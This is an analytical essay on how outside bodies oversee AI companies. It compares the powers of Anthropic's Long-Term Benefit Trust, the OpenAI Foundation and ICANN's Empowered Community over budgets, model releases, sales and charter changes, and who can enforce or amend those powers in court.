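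Unilever kept everything else, including the finances, daily operations and the choice of chief executive.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. According to the board, in 2008 Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the board objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission. If that account is right, the board influenced a costly decision well outside its formal powers.

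The open conflict began in July 2021, when the board decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank by not renewing the Israeli licensee's contract. Ben & Jerry's announced the decision on its website, but its Unilever-appointed chief executive added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had rejected that wording, but the employees who ran the website reported to the chief executive, so the board could only complain to NBC News.

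At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, but it also published disappointing results at about that time, so it's unclear how much the boycott contributed. In June 2022 the licensee whose licence the board had tried to end became the owner of the business, when Unilever gave him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

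The board sued in July 2022, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever then refused to approve the first groups she chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

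In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking statements about Gaza. It later added that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees.

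The courts have given the former directors limited help. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth on 21 August 2026. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments.

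Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that co-founder Ben Cohen considered the appointments improper, while the company said they followed the merger agreement. In June Cohen had accused Magnum of stopping the brand from criticising Trump, according to *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (The Straits Times, 2026). Magnum insisted that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice".

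Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. Magnum has called her conduct as chair "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports.

Fried and Reiter argue from this that guardians can also do too much, whereas most sceptics fear they will do too little. Their reason is that nobody can replace the guardians and nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission well. In their view, the Ben & Jerry's directors harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter add that a boycott fell outside the "historical" and "nonpartisan" mission in the company's documents. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

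Their account shows that insulated directors can cause serious damage, but it also supports the more common sceptical view. The Ben & Jerry's board plainly didn't share Unilever's outlook and was willing to use its powers at great cost. It still lost, because Unilever controlled the money and the employees who had to carry out the board's decisions. The board's power over the brand was not credible, since using it did not produce the result the board wanted.

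Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation have an important advantage over the Ben & Jerry's board, which could not dismiss the chief executive and had to rely on the courts. The Trust and the Foundation choose the directors who appoint the chief executive, so they could change the board if an executive rewrote their statement. Even ICANN's groups, whose powers are also limited to a list, can remove directors who ignore a veto.

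### The record of foundation-owned companies

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from northern Europe, where charitable foundations have controlled large businesses for generations. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three co-authors compared Danish foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies had more stable owners, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

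This doesn't seem to make foundation-owned companies less profitable. Earlier studies had found them at least as profitable, on average, as companies with ordinary investors. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, a 2013 working paper, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen tried to explain why, using data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies did better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance helps a foundation's directors judge the business as an owner would.

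Foundations also use their power over boards. In October 2025 the chair of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and six other directors agreed to leave after a disagreement with the foundation that controls the company, which wanted to replace more of the board than they did.

These cases show that a nonprofit parent can avoid becoming a figurehead without ruining the business. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation was serving the company's commercial interests when it sought a new board, because it thought the old one had responded too slowly to changes in the market. Fried and Reiter argue that the missions of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and of the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey are closely aligned with what investors want. Bosch, the German engineering group, has a mission-driven owner but no outside investors to disappoint. These companies therefore provide little evidence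 about how an owner would act if it had to give up billions of dollars to keep a product off the market.

The Danish studies also measured profits and survival, and a company can do well on both while neglecting its social purpose. Some of the difference may come from selection, since founders are more likely to leave a foundation a sound business than a failing one.

Even with those limits, the finding about distance is a reason to worry about OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also govern the company. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* expresses doubt that people on one-year terms will come to think of themselves as owners, as directors of successful foundations often do.

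The AI companies' finances are also very different. Low debt lets a Danish foundation be patient, while Anthropic would still have to meet its computing commitments during a pause. Fried and Reiter expect that if it paused anyway, competitors without such guardians would rush to take the business it gave up.

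## Which decisions each outside body can reach

Commercial pressure matters only where the outside body has some power over the decision. The Trust can't reject a budget, and the Empowered Community can't veto a decision that isn't listed. OpenAI's arrangement combines a few listed vetoes with power over the board.

### Why no list is complete

Oliver Hart, one of the two economists who coined "amoral drift", had worked on an earlier version of this problem with Sanford Grossman. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), they asked what a company gains by owning an asset when it could sign a contract to use it. Two companies can agree on prices and delivery dates, but they can't foresee every situation, and writing terms for every possible one would cost too much. Someone therefore has to decide what happens when the contract doesn't cover a situation. Grossman and Hart called the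 right to make these decisions *residual control*, and they argued that owning an asset means having residual control over it.

One of their examples comes from insurance. An agent finds customers, an insurer covers them, and either could own the list of policyholders. Their contract can set the agent's commission in detail, but if they disagree about something it doesn't mention, the owner of the list decides who may approach the customers.

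A company's board normally holds residual control. ICANN's bylaws give the board all of the organisation's powers except where the bylaws or articles provide otherwise, so the board makes any decision that is not on the Empowered Community's list. Adding decisions to that list would reduce the board's residual control without eliminating it.

The Trust and the Foundation have residual control only indirectly. They choose the people who exercise it, and they may misjudge those people.

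Grossman and Hart also saw a drawback to giving one side residual control. The other side has less reason to invest, because a later decision might wipe out its gains. By this logic, investors should pay less for shares in a company whose board they can't choose. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's filing warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. They still bought a record amount. They may have wanted the shares enough to accept the risk, or they may expect the trustees never to cost them much money, in which case they agree with the sceptics about how the Trust will behave.

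### Seven decisions in three systems

In the table, "veto" includes a right to refuse approval. "Through directors" means the outside body can't stop the decision directly and has to persuade or replace the directors.

| Decision | Empowered Community (ICANN) | The Trust (Anthropic) | The Foundation (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Veto | Through directors | Through directors |
| Strategic plan | Veto | Through directors | Through directors |
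| Change to the governing documents | Veto | Mostly through directors | Veto over listed changes, otherwise through directors |
| Removal of the chief executive | Through directors | Through directors | Through directors |
| Sale of the company | Veto over a sale of substantially all assets | Through directors | Veto |
| Large supply or financing contract | Through directors | Through directors | Through directors, unless it creates certain voting shares |
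| Release of a risky product | Through directors | Through directors | Veto, through its safety committee |

ICANN doesn't sell products, so the last row uses the nearest equivalent, which is opening a new round of applications for domain endings. Bilanz reported undisclosed blocking rules, and if any of them work without the directors, some entries in the Trust's column should be "veto".

The outside bodies can reach all seven decisions at least through directors, because a board can make or overrule any of them. But this may give them very little influence when executives act without asking the board, or when new directors arrive after the company has done something it can't undo.

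### Why ICANN's groups can reject a budget but not a contract

The bylaws let ICANN make agreements with anyone in service of its mission, and none of the Empowered Community's listed powers covers those agreements. The groups can ask for an independent review if they think a contract breaks the bylaws, but not merely because they think it is a bad deal. For registry and registrar agreements in force on 1 October 2016, the bylaws rule out the argument that the terms exceed ICANN's mission or powers. The same applies to renewals and to later agreements on much the same terms.

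This is a large gap, because ICANN's most important decisions are often about contracts. Its agreements with registries and registrars bring in nearly all of its revenue and determine who runs a domain ending and on what conditions. The budget covers only how ICANN spends its money, so a registry could change hands or gain the right to raise its prices without creating a budget item for the groups to reject. The attempted sale of the .org registry raised this kind of question.

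If ICANN has not yet signed an expensive agreement, the groups can sometimes block it by rejecting the budget that would pay for it. After ICANN signs, the caretaker budget keeps paying suppliers, so rejecting the budget does not affect the agreement. A board that expects opposition to a purchase therefore has a reason to sign before the budget vote.

The groups may also find out about a board decision too late. ICANN must publish its board's resolutions within two business days of a meeting, but the board can withhold some legal matters and anything a contract forbids it to disclose.

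### Strategy and the release of a model

ICANN's groups can reject a five-year strategic plan, while neither AI company's outside body can veto strategy. Strategy may matter more than the release of any one model. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

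If the trustees came to think this plan too dangerous, they would have to elect directors who opposed it, because they would have no document to reject. Those directors would then have to overrule the executives on the central question of the business.

When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment to the Trust, it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The Trust appears able to check a release only through the directors, and it isn't clear that releases must be brought to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for the board to decide. If executives can release models on their own authority, the Trust's directors first have to notice that a release is coming and put it on the agenda.

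OpenAI's committee can stop a release without replacing anyone. The Delaware Department of Justice says the committee's authority covers safety processes for developing and deploying models, and halting a release is the strongest measure the department names.

Even this well-drafted veto would be hard to apply if OpenAI used a powerful new model only for its own research, because there would be no release to halt. The committee could probably still require safety measures, but the company could argue that shutting the model down goes further than the agreements allow, and someone would have to decide what the wording covers.

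### The chief executive and a sale of the company

None of the three outside bodies can dismiss a chief executive directly, and only the OpenAI Foundation can remove one from the company's board. Altman, however, also sits on the Foundation's board. The Empowered Community can't remove ICANN's president from the board. According to loops, Dario Amodei held a seat on Anthropic's board elected by common stockholders before the listing, so the Trust had no power over it.

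Anthropic divides power over a sale of the company between the trustees and the founders. According to Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on matters submitted to stockholders generally, and the Trust's Class T share has no vote on them. Under Delaware law, a merger needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so neither the founders nor the trustees can force one through alone. The founders can block a merger by voting against it, while the trustees can block one only if the directors they elected reject it.

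Most changes to the charter also start with the board, so the Trust's directors can refuse to propose them. The charter in force before the listing gave the Trust one direct veto, over the conversion of its Class T stock into ordinary shares.

### What specific vetoes do better

A veto stops one decision and leaves the directors in place, so it usually costs less than replacing them. Suppose delaying a model would cost a company $1 billion in sales. Replacing directors to get the same delay would cost, say, another $9 billion, because senior staff would leave and customers would wonder who was in charge.

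Overseers who expect the release to do $4 billion of harm would veto it at a cost of $1 billion, but they wouldn't replace the directors at a total cost of $10 billion. If replacing directors is their only power, the board can safely ignore their objections to any harm below $10 billion. They might threaten to replace the directors anyway, but the directors would have little reason to believe them.

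Vetoes can also be faster than changing a board, depending on who holds them. OpenAI's committee can veto on its own, while ICANN's five groups take about ten weeks to reject a budget. Changing a board requires finding people willing to serve and giving them time to learn the facts. Anthropic's trustees left one of their board seats empty for more than four months in 2026, though they would presumably move faster in an emergency.

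Outsiders can also judge more easily whether overseers used a veto well. If a committee halts a model because its safeguards failed a test, outsiders can ask to see the test, and they know to blame the committee if it approves a model whose safeguards then fail.

The reasons for changing a company's leaders are usually harder to establish. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid". An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, and Stokel-Walker writes that people still dispute what happened. Employees who don't know why overseers acted are less likely to support them.

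### What power over the board does better

A body with power over the board can influence decisions that nobody predicted. In 2023 a careful lawyer might have given Anthropic's trustees vetoes over model releases and a sale of the company, but would probably not have thought of loans from a supplier. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, is also offering to lend it money for the rent on its chips. If trustees worried that one supplier was gaining too much influence, those vetoes would not let them block the next loan, but directors who shared their concern could refuse it.

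A company can also redesign a decision to avoid a veto. It might call a new model an update, release it in stages, or license it to a partner that releases it publicly. Directors can object to the decision whatever the company calls it. They also see plans early, when changing them is still cheap, while a veto often comes after the company has spent the money.

This wide reach makes the choice of overseers more important. Frazier called letting five people make decisions of such consequence "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." An overseer with poor judgment and a veto over releases can hold back good models or let bad ones through, while one who controls the board can affect everything the company does.

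New directors also can't reverse every decision their predecessors made. They can withdraw a model that customers use over the internet, but if the company has published the model for anyone to download, they can't get the copies back. They can't cancel a signed contract for free either.

Specific vetoes are therefore most useful for decisions that designers can foresee and that a later board can't easily undo, such as the sale of a company, the release of a dangerous model or a very large contract. An annual budget is easy to foresee, but the board can change course the next year. ICANN's groups have a strong veto over the budget, where they need it less, and none over contracts. On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has the best combination of powers, because it can veto releases and a sale and has power over the board for everything else. But it has no veto over contracts either, and its power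 over the board is less convincing because the Foundation and the company share directors.

### What a budget veto would do at an AI company

A power over budgets like the one ICANN's Empowered Community holds might give Anthropic's trustees only limited control, because the company has already committed much of its future spending to suppliers. Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. That is more than the company's annual revenue, which is about $67 billion at its third-quarter rate.

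In a simplified example, Anthropic's board approves a budget of $100 billion for the coming year. The budget includes $70 billion that the company owes under signed contracts, $20 billion for salaries and other running costs, and $10 billion for new projects. The trustees reject the budget because they think Anthropic is acquiring computing power too quickly. The effect of the rejection depends on what the company may spend without an approved budget.

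| Rule after a rejection | Spending allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A caretaker budget like ICANN's | $90 billion | Only the new projects stop |
| The previous year's level, here $60 billion | $60 billion | Anthropic is $30 billion short of its contracts and running costs |
| No spending until the trustees accept a budget | Nothing | Anthropic stops paying its staff and suppliers |

Under the caretaker rule, the trustees would stop a tenth of the spending, and Anthropic would still get the computing power they objected to. The other two rules would give them a much stronger threat, but carrying it out could make Anthropic default on its contracts even if it had plenty of cash. Zinner reports that Anthropic estimates it will keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale, which would cover the commitments for about 20 months at the current rate. Trustees who want a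 safety-minded company to survive are unlikely to push it into default over a disagreement about growth, and the board would know that.

The trustees would have to act before the company signed for the computing power if they wanted to limit it. Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it, so a contract signed this year can determine much of a budget several years away. Financing strengthens this effect because Anthropic can add the 9 percent interest on the Broadcom notes to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If the company borrowed the full $42 billion at once and the interest compounded yearly, it would owe about $54 billion after three years.

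A financing contract can also create pressure to release products. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. According to Zinner, $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained after it bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing. If delaying a model made Anthropic miss a target, the company could lose funding as well as sales. The directors may have signed such a contract long before anyone knew whether that model would be safe.

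A veto over new contracts above a certain size would reach these decisions in time. The trustees would have to understand chip financing well enough to use the veto, and suppliers might charge more for the delay or sell to a competitor instead. The company could also split a large contract into several small ones, so the rule would have to count related deals together.

A simpler option, which needs no new veto, is for the directors to insist on contracts that let Anthropic postpone deliveries or resell capacity it doesn't need. Such terms would probably cost more, but they would make it cheaper to hold back a model later, whether the executives or directors elected by the Trust decided to do so.

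## Who can change the powers and who can enforce them in court

An outside body's power over a board depends on the document that grants it. A company can remove the power if it can rewrite that document, and it can ignore the document without changing it if nobody can take it to court for doing so.

### ICANN's board needs the groups' consent

ICANN's board can change a standard bylaw with a two-thirds vote of all directors (11 of 16), and the change stands unless the five groups reject it. A change to a Fundamental Bylaw needs a three-quarters vote (12 directors) and takes effect only if the groups approve it. The Empowered Community's powers, its voting thresholds and the amendment rule are all Fundamental Bylaws, so the board can't on its own loosen the amendment rule and then use the looser rule to remove the powers.

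The groups can't rewrite the rules alone either. To lower the four-vote threshold for rejecting a budget, they would have to persuade 12 directors to approve the change. If the directors refused, the groups could only try to replace them.

This protects the groups from the board, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original rules unless both sides want to fix them.

### Anthropic's original "failsafe"

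Anthropic has changed its founding documents before, including its public purpose. Willison (2026) compared the certificates of incorporation the company filed in Delaware. The 2021 version referred to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it allowed three ways of changing the Trust or its rights, according to Morley and colleagues:

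1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the Trust gains the right to elect most of the board.
3. A large enough majority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees.

The time limit on the second route makes sense because once the trustees could choose most of the directors, they would have been asking their own appointees for consent.

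Morley and colleagues call the third route "a kind of failsafe". It protects stockholders if the trustees act badly, and the majority it requires grows over time. Morley and colleagues say the majority grows because the company gains experience and because the need for commitment increases as its technology becomes more powerful.

Zach Stein-Perlman, the AI Lab Watch blogger, obtained the certificate from Delaware and described its thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Holders of 75 percent of the voting stock could approve a change in the early period, and the threshold later rose to 85 percent. Each period also had an alternative route, and the later one required, among other things, 75 percent of the voting common stock held by the founders.

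A change to the certificate also needed support from 75 percent of the board. On the five-member board of the time, that meant four directors, so any two could block a change. The Trust would have had this protection once two of its directors were willing to defend it. But the rule covered only the certificate, not the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

How hard it is to reach an 85 percent threshold depends on who owns the shares. Suppose the trustees block a release that would have added $100 billion to the company's value. Every ordinary stockholder loses money, and someone with 1 percent of the company loses $1 billion. In a private company with a few dozen large investors, nearly all of them might vote to overrule the trustees.

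In a listed company, many small investors never vote. If holders of only 80 percent of the shares vote, they can't reach 85 percent of the total even if they all agree. The same rule could therefore have been a real threat to the trustees before the listing and almost none afterwards.

By September 2026 Anthropic's certificate no longer gave stockholders a way to override the Trust, according to loops. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops presumed that the trust agreement still let a large majority dissolve the Trust, but Anthropic had not yet published that agreement.

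### Can founders and employees override the Trust now?

Delaware law itself gives the Trust some protection. A class of stock normally gets a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, and the Trust holds the only Class T share. Most charter amendments also have to start with the board, where the Trust elects four of seven directors. The founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote is therefore not enough to remove the Trust's rights by amending the charter.

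The risk comes from exceptions that Anthropic has already written into its documents. These can take effect without another amendment, so the Trust would have no new chance to refuse.

Such exceptions do seem to exist. Mowshowitz read the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees a special class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate questions. The employee vote on the designated director is consistent with both accounts, but a vote on one seat is a much smaller power than a vote to end the Trust's control of the board.

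According to KSL, Anthropic's filing shows that it has also planned for the Class T stock ceasing to exist, with the aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The filing covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the stock. The directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these leave a board so much freedom that they are a weak substitute for a holder committed to the mission.

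It is unclear how large a majority of employees an override would require. Four of the seven founders can decide the Class F vote. If a bare majority of the Class E votes were also enough, four founders and just over half the staff could do what once required holders of 85 percent of the voting stock. If the rule required 85 percent of the employees, a fairly small group of them could protect the trustees by blocking the override.

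Employees have some independence from the founders, but the company decides whom to hire and dismiss. It also takes Class E stock away from anyone who leaves to work for a competitor, according to Rijo. An employee who resigned over safety and joined a rival laboratory would therefore lose their vote.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has moved the failsafe from its investors to its founders and employees. The advantage is that an investor who cares only about profit can no longer buy enough shares to remove the Trust. But the trustees are supposed to check the plans of those same founders and employees, and a disagreement about whether to release a model would most likely be with the founders.

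Dario Amodei also has influence over the public shares. Rijo reports that two charities gave him irrevocable proxies to vote their stock. These votes would help him if an override also needed support from Class A holders.

### Changing the rules at OpenAI

OpenAI's managers can't remove the Foundation's main powers by themselves. Suppose they want to change the mission in the company's charter. The change would have to pass through several stages:

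1. OpenAI Group's board proposes the amendment.
2. The Foundation gives the California attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting.
3. The Foundation's board decides whether to give written approval.
4. The stockholders vote, as Delaware law requires for most charter amendments.

The company's bylaws have less protection, because the directors can make many changes to them without the Foundation's approval.

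The third stage is the weakest because the nine directors who sit on both boards could propose a change for the company and then approve it for the Foundation. The notice to California matters because it lets someone who was not involved in making the proposal see it.

The restructuring agreements are harder to change than the charter because OpenAI made them with public officials. Not For Private Gain counts 20 requirements and notes that OpenAI can't ignore or weaken them without risking legal action by the attorneys general.

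The two state attorneys general could still agree to loosen the conditions on OpenAI. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes, should its structure make it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor might care less about the conditions or worry more about losing a large employer. OpenAI's shareholders cannot force the attorneys general to agree to changes, and nobody outside the company can force them to refuse.

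| Arrangement | Who can weaken the outside body's main powers | Is the outside body's consent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN | 12 directors with the approval of at least three of the five groups | Yes |
| Anthropic under the 2023 rules | The trustees with the stockholders, or a large enough majority of stockholders alone | No |
| Anthropic since the listing | Apparently the founders and employees together, at least in some cases | Apparently not always |
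| OpenAI | The company with the Foundation's approval, after notice to California for the most important changes | Yes, but the two boards share most of their directors |

### Getting a court to enforce the powers

ICANN's designers prepared in the most detail for a company that disobeys the rules instead of changing them. They made the Empowered Community a nonprofit association under California law so that it could sue in its own name. The five groups in it had no such legal standing when they only advised the board.

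If the board ignored a valid veto, the groups could seek mediation and then start an independent review, in which outside panellists decide whether ICANN has broken its articles or bylaws. ICANN agrees in its bylaws to be bound by the panel's decision, and a court can enforce it. ICANN also pays the legal costs in such a review for the Empowered Community, which has no money.

Three groups must still agree to bring the case, with no more than one objecting. If the groups disagree, the Empowered Community could therefore be unable to seek a remedy for a clear breach. But people and organisations materially harmed by an ICANN decision can request their own independent review without any group's permission. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers the public a similar process.

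The Trust's strongest legal claim is over who sits on the board. If Anthropic refused to recognise a director the trustees had elected, the Trust could ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to decide whether the election was valid. Any stockholder can do this, so the Trust's single share is enough. The court usually handles these cases quickly, since a company can't safely make decisions while people dispute who its directors are.

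The OpenAI Foundation could use the same procedure to defend its right to appoint directors. Its safety committee's order to halt a release would be harder to enforce in court. If executives ignored the order, the Foundation would have to ask a judge to enforce its contract, and the company could dispute the meaning of "effective approval right". The judge could block the release while considering the dispute, but the Foundation would first have to decide to sue. If that decision belonged to the full board, it would need votes from the shared directors.

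ICANN's directors sign resignations in advance, so its groups should not need a court order to make a removed director leave the board.

### Who can make the trustees do their job

According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees' duties can be enforced by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, under the trust agreement. Delaware law allows this because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue.

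This right should matter only if the trustees break the agreement, so a stockholder who merely disliked the directors they chose would have no case. But the trustees must consider stockholders' interests as part of the Trust's purpose, and a group of investors could accuse them of neglecting those interests. Defending against even a weak claim would take the trustees time and money.

The company and its large investors have far more reason to sue trustees for doing too much than for doing too little. If the trustees stopped asking about safety tests and reappointed one another each year, the people with the right to sue would probably not object.

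The Delaware statute that Morley and colleagues cite covers trusts for noncharitable purposes, so the state's attorney general does not automatically have the role over the Trust that she has over OpenAI's nonprofit. She could still sue Anthropic for breaking ordinary laws, but a failure by the Trust to supervise the company would not by itself be misuse of a charity.

### Suing over the public benefit

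Stockholders in a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance the required interests. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The listing therefore greatly lowered the barrier at Anthropic. Two percent of the company was worth about $30 billion at the offer price, so before the listing only very large investors, or many smaller ones acting together, could have met the test. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91 given by Zinner, $2 million is worth about 22,500 shares.

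A thousand people who each invested $2,000 could together just meet the test. They would also have to satisfy the usual rules for suing on a company's behalf. These normally require them to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made, so a campaigner usually can't buy shares after a dangerous release and then sue over it.

OpenAI Group isn't listed, so the 2 percent rule still applies to it. At its $852 billion valuation, a 2 percent stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation have enough shares, but ordinary employees would have to combine a great many holdings to reach 2 percent.

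The Trust can't bring this kind of case at Anthropic, although it chooses most of the directors who have the duty. Its one share is far less than 2 percent of the total, and a share without economic rights can't have a market value of $2 million. If Trust-elected directors neglected the public benefit, the trustees would have to persuade or replace them.

Members of the public can't sue either, because the directors owe them no duty. One reason for such a rule is the number of possible plaintiffs. Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue, billions of people could, and many would disagree with one another about whether the company was moving too fast or withholding something useful.

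The rule leaves enforcement to people with money in the company. Some stockholders who meet the $2 million test may care a great deal about safety, and the statute doesn't stop them from suing for that reason. A court would still apply the statute's very lenient test to the directors' decisions.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI's charitable purpose

The attorneys general's authority over OpenAI's nonprofit parent gives them a legal route that doesn't exist at Anthropic.

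Not For Private Gain drew from this the ambitious conclusion that the officials could in principle intervene if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission. It argued that they could also act if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

This would cover inaction, which Anthropic's trust agreement deals with poorly. An attorney general who thought the committee had stopped doing its job could ask a court to enforce the members' duties. But the case would be hard to prove, because the committee could say it had considered the evidence and made an honest mistake, and a judge might be reluctant to second-guess a technical decision about an AI model.

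The written conditions are easier to enforce than those general duties. An official can check whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice or published its annual report on the mission without first deciding how dangerous a model is. Regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and executives also give officials information before anything goes wrong. Not For Private Gain suggested that this could produce more oversight in practice than the old structure, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business.

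Jennings said at the time of the restructuring that her Delaware office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". But the office has many other responsibilities and would have to choose a case against OpenAI over others, and OpenAI can afford to defend itself for years.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself by suing in 2024. He had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars in its early years, and he argued that its leaders had betrayed the purpose of his gifts. OpenAI replied that Musk, who had started a competing AI company, wanted to slow it down.

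The law usually leaves such cases to the attorney general. Otherwise, anyone who had donated to a charity could take it to court over a change of plan. California makes some exceptions, including for people the attorney general permits to sue, and a donor may have a claim if the charity accepted the gift for a specific purpose.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She later let Musk take a claim for breach of charitable trust to trial, although OpenAI objected that he had no right to bring it. In May 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, and she accepted that finding.

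Because the case was decided on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. It does suggest that a court may hear a claim from a large donor who can show that a gift had specific conditions. But other courts don't have to follow this one trial judge's approach, and it doesn't help people who never donated. For almost everyone OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit, the attorneys general remain the only realistic enforcers.

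| What someone wants to enforce | Who can usually go to court or binding review |
|---|---|
| ICANN's bylaws | The Empowered Community, and people or organisations that a breach has materially harmed |
| The Trust's right to elect directors | The Trust |
| The trustees' duties | Anthropic, and stockholders with a large enough stake held for long enough |
| A public benefit corporation's balancing duty | Stockholders who together meet the section 367 test |
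| The Foundation's charitable purpose | The attorneys general, and perhaps a donor whose gift had specific conditions |
| The restructuring agreements | The attorneys general |

### Which documents people can read

Outsiders can't judge a power without seeing the rules for changing it. ICANN publishes its bylaws, so anyone can work out how many groups have to agree before the board can take a power away. It must also post the Empowered Community's proceedings on its website.

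Anthropic disclosed much less before its listing. Willison noted that because it is not a nonprofit, it doesn't have to make the annual public filings that nonprofits make to the US tax authorities. People could get its certificate from Delaware, but the trust agreement and a voting agreement mentioned in the certificate remained private.

That secrecy mattered because an agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if its drafters were careful and no one intended that result. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust's task of acting against people with enormous financial incentives is hard to write into a contract.

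Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement in October 2026. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits, along with five charter and bylaw documents and a stockholders' agreement, but no separate agreement called a voting agreement. Private companies often end voting agreements when they go public, and the stockholders' agreement may contain some of the same terms. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding, so readers can't see everything that might make a pause expensive.

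OpenAI's agreement with California is public, and outsiders have also been able to study the company's certificate of incorporation. People can therefore read who must approve a change to the Foundation's powers, but the contract and board resolution that define its safety committee's authority are unpublished.

### Is a power worth much if the company can amend it?

The argument against amendable powers is that overseers matter most when they want to stop something profitable, which is also when others have the strongest reason to remove them. A company that can rewrite the rules to disqualify its critics, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's, can remove them when their objections become expensive.

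Stein-Perlman argued that an override can restrain trustees even if nobody votes on it. They may hold back their objections until a crisis, then decide that losing the Trust would do more harm than conceding.

But an arrangement that nobody could amend would be dangerous too. Trustees can choose their own successors, renew one another's terms and make mistakes. They might block a model that would have prevented a disaster, or approve everything because they had become too attached to the company. If no one could correct this, bad decisions could stand for decades, even if the 2023 design was well intended.

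Fried and Reiter, who thought the Ben & Jerry's directors had done too much, take this risk seriously. According to Fortune, they consider Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's because a large majority of investors can end the Trust.

That reply justifies some form of override, but not giving it to people who would profit from the blocked decision. Investors would have gained from a release that the old trustees opposed. Founders and many employees would gain from such a release now, and the founders would also be defending their own judgment. ICANN avoids this problem by requiring the groups' consent, but it has no good remedy if the groups themselves are the problem.

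The timing of an override matters as well as who votes on it. If founders and employees could end the Trust's control within a week, they could use the vote to save a particular release from being blocked. A one-year delay would still let them remove trustees who had become reckless or passive, but would keep the trustees' directors in office long enough to stop the disputed model.

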